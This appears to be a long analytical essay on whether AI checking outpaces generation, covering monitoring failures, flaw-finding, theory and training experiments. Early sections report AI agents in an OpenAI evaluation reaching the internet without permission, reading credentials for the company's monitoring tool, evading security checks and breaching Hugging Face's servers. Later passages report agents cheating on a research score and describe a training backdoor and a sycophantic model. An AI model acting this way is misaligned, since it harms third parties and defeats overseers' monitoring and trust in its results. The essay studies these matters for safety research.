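A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI's report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, documents a failure of this kind. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network during an evaluation. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. In July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

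OpenAI concluded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. This is a weaker claim than saying that stopping the evaluation in June would have prevented the breach. Still, the monitor's alert was correct and people investigated it, so a better monitor might have made no difference.

Two employees had also warned executives by email that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. A longer version of their New York Times article, reprinted by DT Next under the same title, adds that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman told the reporters that the company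 takes such concerns seriously but needs to move faster.

Warnings are easier to dismiss when they are vague and the numbers look good. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in that testing. OpenAI launched the update because formal evaluations looked good and trial users liked it. The company began withdrawing it within days and later called the launch "the wrong call". The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The case thus also illustrates the problem of optimising against a flawed proxy.

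A warning can also have no effect because it falls below the threshold for action. In June 2025, OpenAI staff flagged the account of a ChatGPT user who later became the suspect in a mass shooting in Canada. According to Fortune (2026), about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company. According to The Decoder, the activity didn't meet OpenAI's standard for reporting, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". That decision is hard to judge without knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

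False alarms give people a sensible reason to ignore warnings. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 test runs, ten of them dangerous, and catches nine of the ten. If it also flags 1% of the harmless runs, it produces about 100 false alarms, and only about one alarm in twelve is real. If it instead flags one harmless run in 10,000, nine alarms in ten are real, and ignoring one is much harder to defend. A more accurate checker can therefore change what people do, provided its track record is good enough to show them that it is accurate. It helps less when a company believes the warning but gives priority to the release date.

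People can also trust a checker too much. Forethought fears that a tool that wins trust early could keep it without deserving it, because people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that others have adopted. Someone with an agenda might deliberately build such a tool. Forethought thinks it perhaps more likely that a mediocre tool will arrive first and then recommend itself over its rivals, because that would profit its maker. For example, a city deciding whether to replace a critic it had used for ten years might ask that critic for advice.

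Forethought proposes making tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Organisations that can't afford to build the best tools could publish evaluations of them instead. Forethought doesn't think that holding back from building tools would help, because some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, and it might be worse if the people most worried about misplaced trust left others to build it. That seems right, but people may ignore audits, as they may ignore other warnings.

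### Flaw-finding for defenders and attackers

Checking software for security flaws is also hazardous because attackers can use a correct report to find the flaw that defenders need to fix. One of the evaluations in which OpenAI's agents misbehaved tests, according to Axios, whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. During the same episode, agents used a recently disclosed flaw to take control of a machine underlying their testing environment. Disclosure is meant to get flaws repaired, but attackers can also read the notice before the repair is made.

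Attackers can also target the checker itself. The agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also reports a finding by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. This shows that the models of 2026 can work around a check, which the models of 2022 couldn't. The case doesn't quite match the manipulation of proxies that Gao and colleagues anticipated, because those checks weren't the reward the agents were training on.

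The usual answer is to give defenders access first. Repairing a flaw removes it for every attacker, so a head start can bring a lasting benefit, but the speed of repair limits that benefit. If a new tool finds 10,000 flaws and defenders can fix 100 a day, a head start of 30 days leaves 7,000 open. At 300 a day, it leaves 1,000, and an attacker may need only one. In Anthropic's experience, defenders now find flaws faster than they can fix them, which suggests that repair is the main constraint. Companies may also fail to pay attention to the flaws reported to them. In the New York Times article that DT Next reprinted, independent researchers who reported flaws to OpenAI say that the company disregarded them at first, though OpenAI says it acted immediately.

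Writing a fix is a form of generation, so in this field, advancing AI's ability to check ahead of its ability to generate could leave people less safe for a while. A head start for defenders would work best if it came with better tools for writing fixes.

### If checkers became very accurate

A judge can be right about 99.9% of ordinary plans and still have a weakness that a generator finds in training, so a high average score wouldn't answer the argument about optimisation pressure. The judge would need to be accurate on whatever plans a generator can learn to write. A sound proof checker meets that condition for proofs, and the argument wouldn't apply to a checker of flood plans that met it too.

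Undetected misdirection would disappear as well, but people might not know that it had. On questions without ground truth, an excellent adviser and a subtly misleading one could look the same, and the city would still have to decide which to believe. Greater accuracy would therefore mainly help with false alarms, leaving much of the problem of trust in place, along with pressure from release dates and people who don't want to hear the answer.

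Only the argument about software flaws would get stronger if checkers were perfect. An attacker with a perfect flaw-finder would have a complete list of ways in, and each would stay open until somebody fixed it.

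## Is checking easier than generating?

A council that could not design a flood barrier might still be able to judge one. The case for advancing checking first depends on AI systems' work also being generally easier to judge than to produce. If judging a plan takes as much ability as writing it, people will be unable to judge AI systems' plans once those systems plan better than they do, and any critic they rely on will have to be as capable as the planner.

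### Leike's claim

In December 2022, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, gave the best-known argument that checking is easier than generating. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he claimed that this is true in most fields, including alignment research. If so, people can build a system that does alignment research about as well as they do, let it propose ways to make very capable AI systems safe, and spend their own time judging the proposals. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described the same idea as a common theme of scalable oversight.

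His examples come from sport, shopping and management. Millions of people can tell who is winning a football match, though very few can play at that level. Shoppers who could never build a smartphone can say which of two they prefer. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working, and if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would do better.

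He also estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review (four reviewers at three hours each). But when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. With the same acceptance rate and 77% agreement, the second committee would accept about 54% of the papers that the first one accepted, which is roughly twice what chance would give but hardly reassuring. Even when the committees agree, they may both have made the same mistake.

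Leike himself lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a file contains an encrypted picture of a dog. He also has two reservations that matter more for AI. Work designed to fool the checker may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. He also isn't sure how much easier checking is than generating when the checker can't try the thing out. Nobody should run a program that might be malicious just to test it, and writing a new one could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

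Leike's later writing is more cautious about hard tasks with no clear standard of success. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reports that his team worked on judging such tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. He still expects people to be able to follow a human-level AI researcher's work, because it is in their own field. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, argues that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

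This is consistent with what he wrote in 2022. Checking can take a small fraction of the effort that writing takes a person and still become the bottleneck once AI can write with almost no human effort. At 12 hours a paper, reviewing 1,000 AI-written papers would take one person about six years of full-time work.

### A route through every city

Leike's first example comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. One such problem is finding a route that visits each of 30 cities exactly once when roads join only some pairs of them. There are about $2.7\times10^{32}$ orders in which to visit the cities. Better methods avoid trying them all, but with a standard one each extra city still roughly doubles the work, so 30 more cities make the search about a billion times longer. Checking a proposed route stays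 easy, because you only have to confirm that every city appears once and that a road joins each city to the next.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence, such as a route, that a computer can check within such a bound. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, the route problem is one of those problems. Even then, only the hardest maps of each size need be difficult, and many real maps are easy.

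The quick check works only when the answer is yes. No known kind of short evidence would always prove that a map has *no* such route. Claiming that a flood plan has a serious flaw is like claiming that a route exists, because a critic can point to the substation and an engineer can look at the map. But the city wants to be sure that the plan has no serious flaw, which is more like claiming that no route exists. Some questions look even harder. For example, whether an action is the first step in a plan to seize power depends on how everyone else might respond and what the system could do after each response.

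When a task has only one right answer, checking is never harder than generating, because a checker can ignore the submitted work, do the task again and compare the answers. Zhou's judge worked this way, and it became much more accurate once it had to commit to its own answer first. Redoing the task doesn't help with open-ended work, because many different answers can be good. An engineer who has written an excellent flood plan, for example, still doesn't know whether the plan she was asked to check is any good.

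### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses this to argue that verification isn't easier than generation in general. It's easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever.

Suppose a program H could always decide whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

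Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied that someone who asks for a halting program doesn't have to accept any program she is given. If she receives one that searches arithmetic for a proof that 0 = 1 and halts if it finds one, she can send it back and ask for a program that obviously halts. He compared this with asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a pile of 6.000001 inches is tall enough would be very difficult, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

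How hard something is to check depends partly on what evidence the generator has to supply with it. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in almost no time, but nobody knows a practical way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who made the number also supplies the factors, the check is easy.

Wentworth's example shows that checking isn't always easier than generating. It doesn't show that any particular program is hard to check, because Turing's result rules out only a method that works on every program, including programs built to defeat it. Christiano's reply shows that a requester who can refuse an answer needs to recognise only some of the good ones. This protects her only if at least one good answer is simple enough for her to check and she knows when she can't tell whether an answer is good.

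Meeting the first condition may mean accepting worse solutions. If the council rejected every plan that relies on electric pumps, the remaining plans would be easier to check, but the riverside might flood more. The hardest problems may have no solution that people can follow.

Wentworth mainly attacks the second condition. A deceptive generator will look for work that the requester wrongly believes she understands, so she won't send it back. Leike mentions a realistic case where someone who controls only the random numbers used to train a model plants a hidden backdoor in it. A reviewer who hasn't heard of this trick will approve the training code.

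Christiano accepts that a flaw can be very hard to find, but attributes nearly all of that difficulty to the attacker's advantage of being able to hide it in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. Once somebody finds a security hole, others can usually confirm it easily, so AI systems could search for flaws and people could confirm them. Another participant in the discussion objected that confirming and repairing individual flaws doesn't show that none is left. This seems to be the reply's real weakness, because the reply turns a question about checking in principle into a practical question about how thoroughly the AI systems search.

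### Whether buyers notice

The argument about programs reflects a wider disagreement about everyday delegation. Christiano is confident that checking is easier largely because people constantly buy or commission things they couldn't make, and are often right to be satisfied. Wentworth thinks this experience is misleading because people choose to delegate the tasks whose results they can check. Those tasks are the easiest to buy and sell, so they are far more common in the economy than in a random selection of tasks.

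Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about this using the example of portable air conditioners. A machine with a single hose blows indoor air outside, so warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. Wentworth took the popularity of these machines as a sign that buyers can miss a serious flaw. Christiano thought the flaw was smaller and the buyers were less mistaken than Wentworth believed.

Christiano also asked for an example of software with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answered that if such cases existed, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that there are none. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately baffling code and at juries. He took the unreliability of juries to show that ordinary people often can't verify a lawyer's correct argument, but this is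 weak evidence because juries can go wrong for many other reasons.

He is right about the missing examples, but researchers can look for them by planting flaws in a piece of work and counting how often reviewers miss them. Leike proposes experiments of this kind, in which researchers deliberately make answers better or worse and measure how well people can tell the difference, with and without AI assistance. These experiments would give a miss rate only for the flaws that researchers think of planting, and an adversary might think of worse ones.

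Leike's examples suggest that buyers notice poor quality when ordinary use reveals it. A smartphone owner soon finds out whether the battery lasts. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell without laboratory equipment whether a pill contains what the label claims, and Leike notes that the market is full of poor products. Owners of a flood barrier learn less about its quality than phone owners do, because the barrier looks the same on every dry day whether or not it works.

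### Putting a number on it

Researchers can measure the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model answers a share $g$ of questions correctly, and that when it judges its answers afterwards, it accepts a share $a$ of the right ones and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. A simple version of the gap is then

$$\Delta=\underbrace{g\,a+(1-g)(1-b)}_{\text{judged correctly}}-\underbrace{g}_{\text{answered correctly}}.$$

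The formula has an awkward property. A model that answers 5% of questions correctly and rejects everything it sees will judge 95% of its answers correctly, which gives it a gap of 90 points and no ability to judge at all. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, who define the gap in this way for a model judging itself, therefore use a stricter measure when the candidate answers come from users. If a share $\alpha$ of those candidates is wrong, they score the judge by

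$$U'_V=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,(1-b)-\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha).$$

The last term is the score that a judge could get by always giving the commoner verdict.

The gap can also be negative. If $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 12%, the gap is 34 points for a model that answers half the questions correctly, but −9 for one that answers 90% correctly. Papers have made claims in both directions. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalised the gap and measured it on popular benchmarks. *The Generative AI Paradox: "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand"* (Peter West and colleagues, 2023) had argued nearly the opposite.

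To find out how the gap arises, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts that no model could have seen in training, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them. The models came from four families and had 3 to 14 billion weights. After each pass through the data, the researchers tested whether each model could name the cure, confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure, and reject a wrong one.

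Models of every family and both sizes learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. For a stretch of training, a model could judge candidate answers well but produce almost none itself. More training closed this gap for most models. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise those answers declined slowly and levelled off.

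A third result shows a weakness in checkers. The researchers changed the answer to a factual question and trained the models on the new version. The models began producing the new answer but still accepted the old one, because nothing in the training data showed that it was out of date. A critic that learned a city's new building code this way might approve walls that met only the old code.

The invented facts are short and clean, and were introduced in late training rather than in pretraining. Davidson and colleagues therefore also tested commercial models on real records from 2002 to 2024. The models could both produce and recognise facts repeated on many web pages, such as recent closing values of the S&P 500 share index. They couldn't do both for winning lottery numbers, which few pages repeat, from any year. Basketball scores fell in between. On games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4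 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. More reasoning didn't close the gap between producing and recognising facts.

After adjusting for guessing, GPT 5.4 was about 18 points better at judging than at recall. It got 84% on judging and 50% on recall, a gap of 34 points, but guessing earns half marks on a yes-or-no question and almost none when the model has to name a score. The 84% for judging is 68% of the way from the 50% expected by guessing to 100%.

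Even the smaller lead is useful. If Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right, asking GPT 5.4 for the score is a coin toss. When asked about each claim separately, the model accepts only Alice's claim 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time, with no clear winner in the remaining cases. These percentages come from multiplying the separate rates, so they hold only if the model's errors on the two claims are independent.

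Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from a computational gap, as in the route problem, and an aesthetic gap, as when a reader recognises great prose but can't write it. They measured only the factual gap, but a flood plan involves all three. Because the factual gap comes from patchy knowledge, it is largest where a model was trained on a little text about a subject, and vanishes where it was trained on plenty or none. It therefore gives no reason to expect models to judge novel plans better than they write them.

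### What research can be tested

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, a score is enough to evaluate the result. In normal science, people have to interpret results and decide whether an experiment was a good one, but they can run further experiments and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political argument, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and they don't later get to see the answer.

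He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a poor record of evaluating conceptual research, where disagreements persist for generations. Research is also harder to judge in fields where it is harder to test. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Much alignment research is normal science, but some of it is conceptual, including work on overall strategy and on arguments that a system is safe to release.

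The experiment by Wen and colleagues belongs to the first category. They gave nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{trained student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The score couldn't show whether their methods would work elsewhere or whether they had cheated, so both had to be checked separately. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, and gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Some agents had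 also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher. Limiting how often the agents could request a score prevented such cheating only when the limit was about ten requests in hundreds of hours of work.

So the number took moments to compute, but people still had to design the test, catch the cheating and find out whether the result held elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had similar agents work on ten known faults, such as deception, that public benchmarks measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks could measure whether a fix worked, without relying on a person's fallible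 judgment.

For conceptual research, Leike instead argues that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, even someone who solved the problem could never convince anyone else. Carlsmith replies that researchers judging a colleague's work usually have good reason to believe that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. With an AI system, they may have to rely on the work alone. He would therefore automate the testable research first, then use it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

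The testable part may be hard to isolate. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* observes that even a routine programming task involves dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which odd results to mention, and that checking them all twice is impractical.

### The gap by domain

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard to check" covers several different problems. A survey of the ground under the pumping stations is expensive, and a forecast of flooding over 25 years is slow to resolve. Money would solve the first problem and waiting would solve the second, but neither would settle which districts to protect, because that choice has no agreed standard.

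| Domain | What a check consists of | How long feedback takes | Is the gap measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks each step against fixed rules | Usually seconds or minutes, once someone has written the proof formally | Theory supports a large gap, given the usual belief about P and NP. OpenAI's timings for its proposed Navier–Stokes solution are a single case |
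| Code with tests | Running the tests, and reading the code for what they miss | Seconds for the tests, months or more for hidden faults | Measurable for faults that tests catch, assumed for the rest |
| Facts | Comparing a claim with a reliable record | Minutes | Measured by Davidson and colleagues. It opens and closes with how much a model has read |
| Empirical research | Examining the method, repeating the experiment, testing new predictions | Hours to years | Partly measured, mostly as agreement between reviewers |
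| Conceptual argument | Thinking and arguing | No fixed time, and perhaps never | Assumed |
| Long-range plans | Criticism and forecasts now, outcomes later | Years or decades | Assumed |

A long-range plan also contains smaller claims that belong in the upper rows. The council still has to judge, after checking those, how the river and the town will change over decades and whose homes to protect. Nobody has measured whether an AI critic is better at those judgements than the planner it criticises.

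## Can training improve checking without improving generation?

Suppose a developer wants to give the city a better critic of flood plans, so it trains a model's weights on thousands of judgements and nothing else. Will that model also get better at writing flood plans? When a checker improves a separate generator through selection, reward or revision, somebody has to connect the two. Any improvement here would happen inside the critic, so rules about who may use its verdicts could not prevent it.

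A mathematical proof shows that a model can learn to judge perfectly while remaining useless at generating. In several experiments, however, models trained only to judge also got better at generating. These results are compatible, but it isn't obvious which of them applies to a critic of flood plans.

### A judge that can't produce

Developers can turn a language model into a reward model in two ways. An explicit reward model has an added component that converts the language model's internal representation of a request and an answer into a number. An implicit reward model has no added component. Its score depends on how much likelier training has made the language model to write that answer:

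$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ is the answer. The model wrote $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ before training and writes it with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ afterwards. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores.

An implicit model judges answers with the same probabilities it uses to write them, so one might expect it to learn both skills together. Implicit models also tend to judge less well than explicit models. A natural explanation was that implicit models had to learn to produce good answers, while explicit models only had to recognise them.

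Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that learning to judge doesn't require learning to produce. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to $x$, so that $\pi(C(x)\mid x)$ is the chance that the model answers correctly. According to the theorem, an implicit model can be a verifier with margin $\delta$ even if, for every request,

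$$\pi(C(x)\mid x)\le\pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x)\mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

This can happen if we multiply the probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the incorrect ones alone, and then scale all the probabilities down so that they add up to 1. The scaling affects every answer equally, so correct answers still score exactly $\delta$ more than incorrect ones. It also can't raise any probability, so the chance of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

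If $\delta/\beta=5$, that factor is about 148. A model that had one chance in a billion of writing a valid route through a large map would now have about one in seven million, so it would still almost never write one, even though it could recognise any valid route.

The separation is much weaker where the model already had a reasonable chance of solving the problem. If it originally solved a mathematics problem 1% of the time, the same construction raises that to 60%. Any implicit verifier with this margin must improve at generation in the same way, because training must have multiplied the probability of each correct answer by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the factor for each incorrect one. The odds of a correct answer therefore rise by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$, here from 1:99 to about 3:2. A developer could avoid this by using a tiny margin, since an answer needs only a slightly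 higher score to rank first. But an implicit verifier that scores correct answers well above incorrect ones must also become better at generating correct answers to any problem it could already sometimes solve.

Explicit models allow more separation between checking and generation. A developer could freeze the language model and train only the added component, which would leave the model's writing unchanged, but the judge could then use only information already in the frozen model's representations. Razin and colleagues' explicit models don't have this restriction, because training also adjusts the rest of the weights.

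They tested the theorem on the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every city once and ends where it started. They trained Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new pairs, the explicit version picked the valid route 98.0% of the time and the implicit version 99.3%. When the implicit version had to write routes itself, it produced no valid ones, even for the maps it had trained on.

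So a model can learn to check without learning to generate. But this was a favourable case, because routes are easy to check and Pythia-1B was presumably far from being able to find them.

Razin and colleagues say implicit models are weak because they rely on an answer's exact wording, which makes them less accurate when someone paraphrases or translates it. A developer who wants a critic separate from the planner would therefore often have a second reason to choose an explicit model.

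### Training on verdicts alone

Much of the evidence that training in judging also improves generation comes from mathematics. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, took three small models from the open Qwen2.5 family. They trained one copy of each to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions. The judging copies went through four steps again and again:

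1. The current model answers a batch of problems, and a program compares the answers with a key.
2. The researchers discard malformed answers and problems that the model always gets wrong, then select equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
3. The model sees a problem with one of these answers, reasons in writing, and says whether the answer is correct.
4. It earns a reward if its verdict is right. It never earns one for solving a problem.

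On six sets of mathematics problems, the judging copies solved about as many as the solving copies. The judging copies averaged 21.7% against the solving copies' 20.2% at 1.5 billion weights, 29.5% against 28.5% at 3 billion, and 38.4% against 38.9% at 7 billion. The largest judging copy used about a quarter as many tokens per problem as the largest solving copy, 1,152 against 4,458.

The judging copy matched the solving copy at solving problems, but this is little evidence that training a judge also improves solving unless the solving copy had itself learned something from training. The main comparison doesn't include the models' scores before training. The paper's tables give those scores only for the smallest model, on four of the six problem sets. In these tests, each model answered each problem many times, and its most common answer was scored. The untrained model averaged 23.1%, the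 solving copy 23.4% and the judging copy 25.1%.

Training this model to solve problems had helped it very little, so the copy trained to judge could easily match the copy trained to solve. Voting also helps inconsistent models more than consistent ones, so the untrained model may have been further behind on single attempts. For the two larger models, the tables don't show how much either kind of training helped.

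### How much carries over

Three other experiments include a starting score, and their results differ widely. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most directly comparable to Chen and colleagues' work. It used the same collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems and the same model family, but started from base models instead of versions that already followed instructions. Yang, Wang and colleagues first trained each model on 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5 to teach it what a critique should look like. They then trained one copy only on judging and another only on solving.

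In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. They compared it with a copy of the same model trained on a different, larger set of examples to answer questions.

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model to write programs that pass tests and another to judge whether a given program was correct. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests.

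The table gives average scores for producing answers, not for judging them:

| Experiment | Weights | Before this training | Trained only to judge | Trained only to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | 1.5 billion | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | 3 billion | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | 7 billion | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 |
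| Chen and colleagues, mathematics, by vote | 1.5 billion | 23.1 | 25.1 | 23.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, images | 7 billion | 53.7 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| Ruan and colleagues, programming | 4 billion | 44.8 | 44.5 | 45.7 |

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training in judging raised the solving score by 6 to 8 points at every model size, while training in solving raised it by 15 to 27. The gain from judging was 25% of the gain from solving for the smallest model, 31% for the middle one and 44% for the largest. If that share keeps growing with size, improving checking without improving generation will be hardest in the largest models, which matter most. But three small models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and the largest started from a much higher score, which left less room for training in solving to raise it.

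The different starting points may explain why Chen and colleagues found the two kinds of training roughly equal while Yang and colleagues didn't. A base model can learn a lot from practice at solving problems, including the habit of finishing with an answer in the right form. A model that follows instructions has already learned much of this.

The programming result looks most like separation, because the judging copy ended up slightly worse at programming than before. On one set of hard problems, the judging copy's score fell from 20.9 to 17.6. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, it rose from 54.2 to 56.6, the same gain as the solving copy's. Both gains may be slightly inflated, because Ruan and colleagues also used that test to choose which saved version of each model to keep. They suggest that too much practice at judging biases a model towards assessing solutions instead of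 writing long ones. The judging copy may have become better at reasoning about programs but worse at writing whole ones.

Training would have separated checking from generation only if the copy had also become a better judge, but the published comparison of these copies covers only programming. A related copy, which spent a fifth of its training on judging and the rest on programming, later chose among ten of its own programs. It judged each one 64 times, but choosing this way brought no improvement.

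### When companies combine the two

All four experiments found that some practice at judging can improve generation when added to training on solutions. This is the relevant finding for a company that wants a better generator, because it has no reason to train only on judgements if training on solutions works better.

| Experiment | Trained only to produce | With some judging added |
|---|---|---|
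| Yang and colleagues, 7 billion weights | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 45.7 | 47.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7 billion weights | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, images | 56.7 | 57.5 |

Part of the gain in the first and last rows may come from extra training, but Ruan and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and replaced a fifth of the programming tasks with judging tasks. How solving and judging are combined also matters. Chen and colleagues got their improvement by alternating between periods of each. When they mixed both into every step, the 7-billion-weight model scored 37.2, worse than with solving alone. The image model also did worse with mixed training.

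Practice at judging can also prepare a model for solving. Chen and colleagues trained some models for 400 steps on judging, then 600 on solving. At every size, these models roughly matched or beat models trained on solving for all 1,000 steps.

The gains are small, about one to three points, and come from small models, but they are the strongest evidence here for the objection that better checkers make better generators. If someone published a good method for training critics, companies would probably try adding it to the training of their generators, even if a model trained only to criticise were a poor generator.

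### Does learning to produce improve judging?

Chen and colleagues say that the effect runs in one direction, so that learning to judge improves solving but learning to solve doesn't improve judging. If so, ordinary training would leave checking behind, which is a reason to work on it deliberately. They tested this by having each model judge solutions that a different model had written. These are the percentages judged correctly:

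| Weights | Untrained | Trained only to solve | Trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.58 | 45.95 | 62.31 |
| 3 billion | 59.82 | 55.19 | 65.69 |
| 7 billion | 64.46 | 68.84 | 69.50 |

The claim fits the smallest model. In the middle-sized model, training in solving made judging worse. In the largest, training in solving improved judging by 4.38 points and training in judging improved it by 5.04, so the asymmetry almost disappears. The effect doesn't change steadily with model size, so one can't extrapolate from it.

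Yang and colleagues have indirect evidence that solving helps judging. Their models judged better after practising both skills than after practising only judging, and the largest scored 78.6% against 73.8%. These findings would be consistent if solving teaches a model much of the mathematics it needs for judging, but the model needs some practice at judging to use it.

The asymmetry was much stronger with images. The untrained model scored 62.0 on tests of judging. Training it to judge raised this to 68.1, while training it to answer questions lowered it to 57.2. The two kinds of training improved its answers by about the same amount, 2.7 and 3.0 points.

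That result is more encouraging for the checking-first programme than the table of production scores suggests. A developer can push checking ahead even if generation also improves, provided checking improves more, as it did in the image experiment. But points on different tests aren't the same unit, so subtracting 2.7 from 6.1 doesn't measure checking's lead over generation.

### Learning from written critiques

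Developers can also train a model on written critiques instead of verdicts. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained three models with 7 billion weights to imitate 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o. The critiques were about answers to questions from educational websites, mostly on mathematics. Other copies learned to imitate answers, which either came from the same websites and had GPT-4o's approval or were written by GPT-4o itself. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

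| Model | Untrained | Imitating approved answers | Imitating GPT-4o's answers | Imitating critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

GPT-4o was much stronger than these models, so they may have learned mathematics from it instead of learning to criticise. The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers partly addresses this worry, because both copies had the same teacher. But a critique that finds and fixes an error can contain more mathematics than a plain answer. When a weaker teacher, GPT-4o mini, wrote the critiques, the last model's score fell from 57.1 to 52.0, so some of the benefit seems to come from the teacher's knowledge. Length doesn't explain the advantage, since a version with shorter critiques still reached 55.2.

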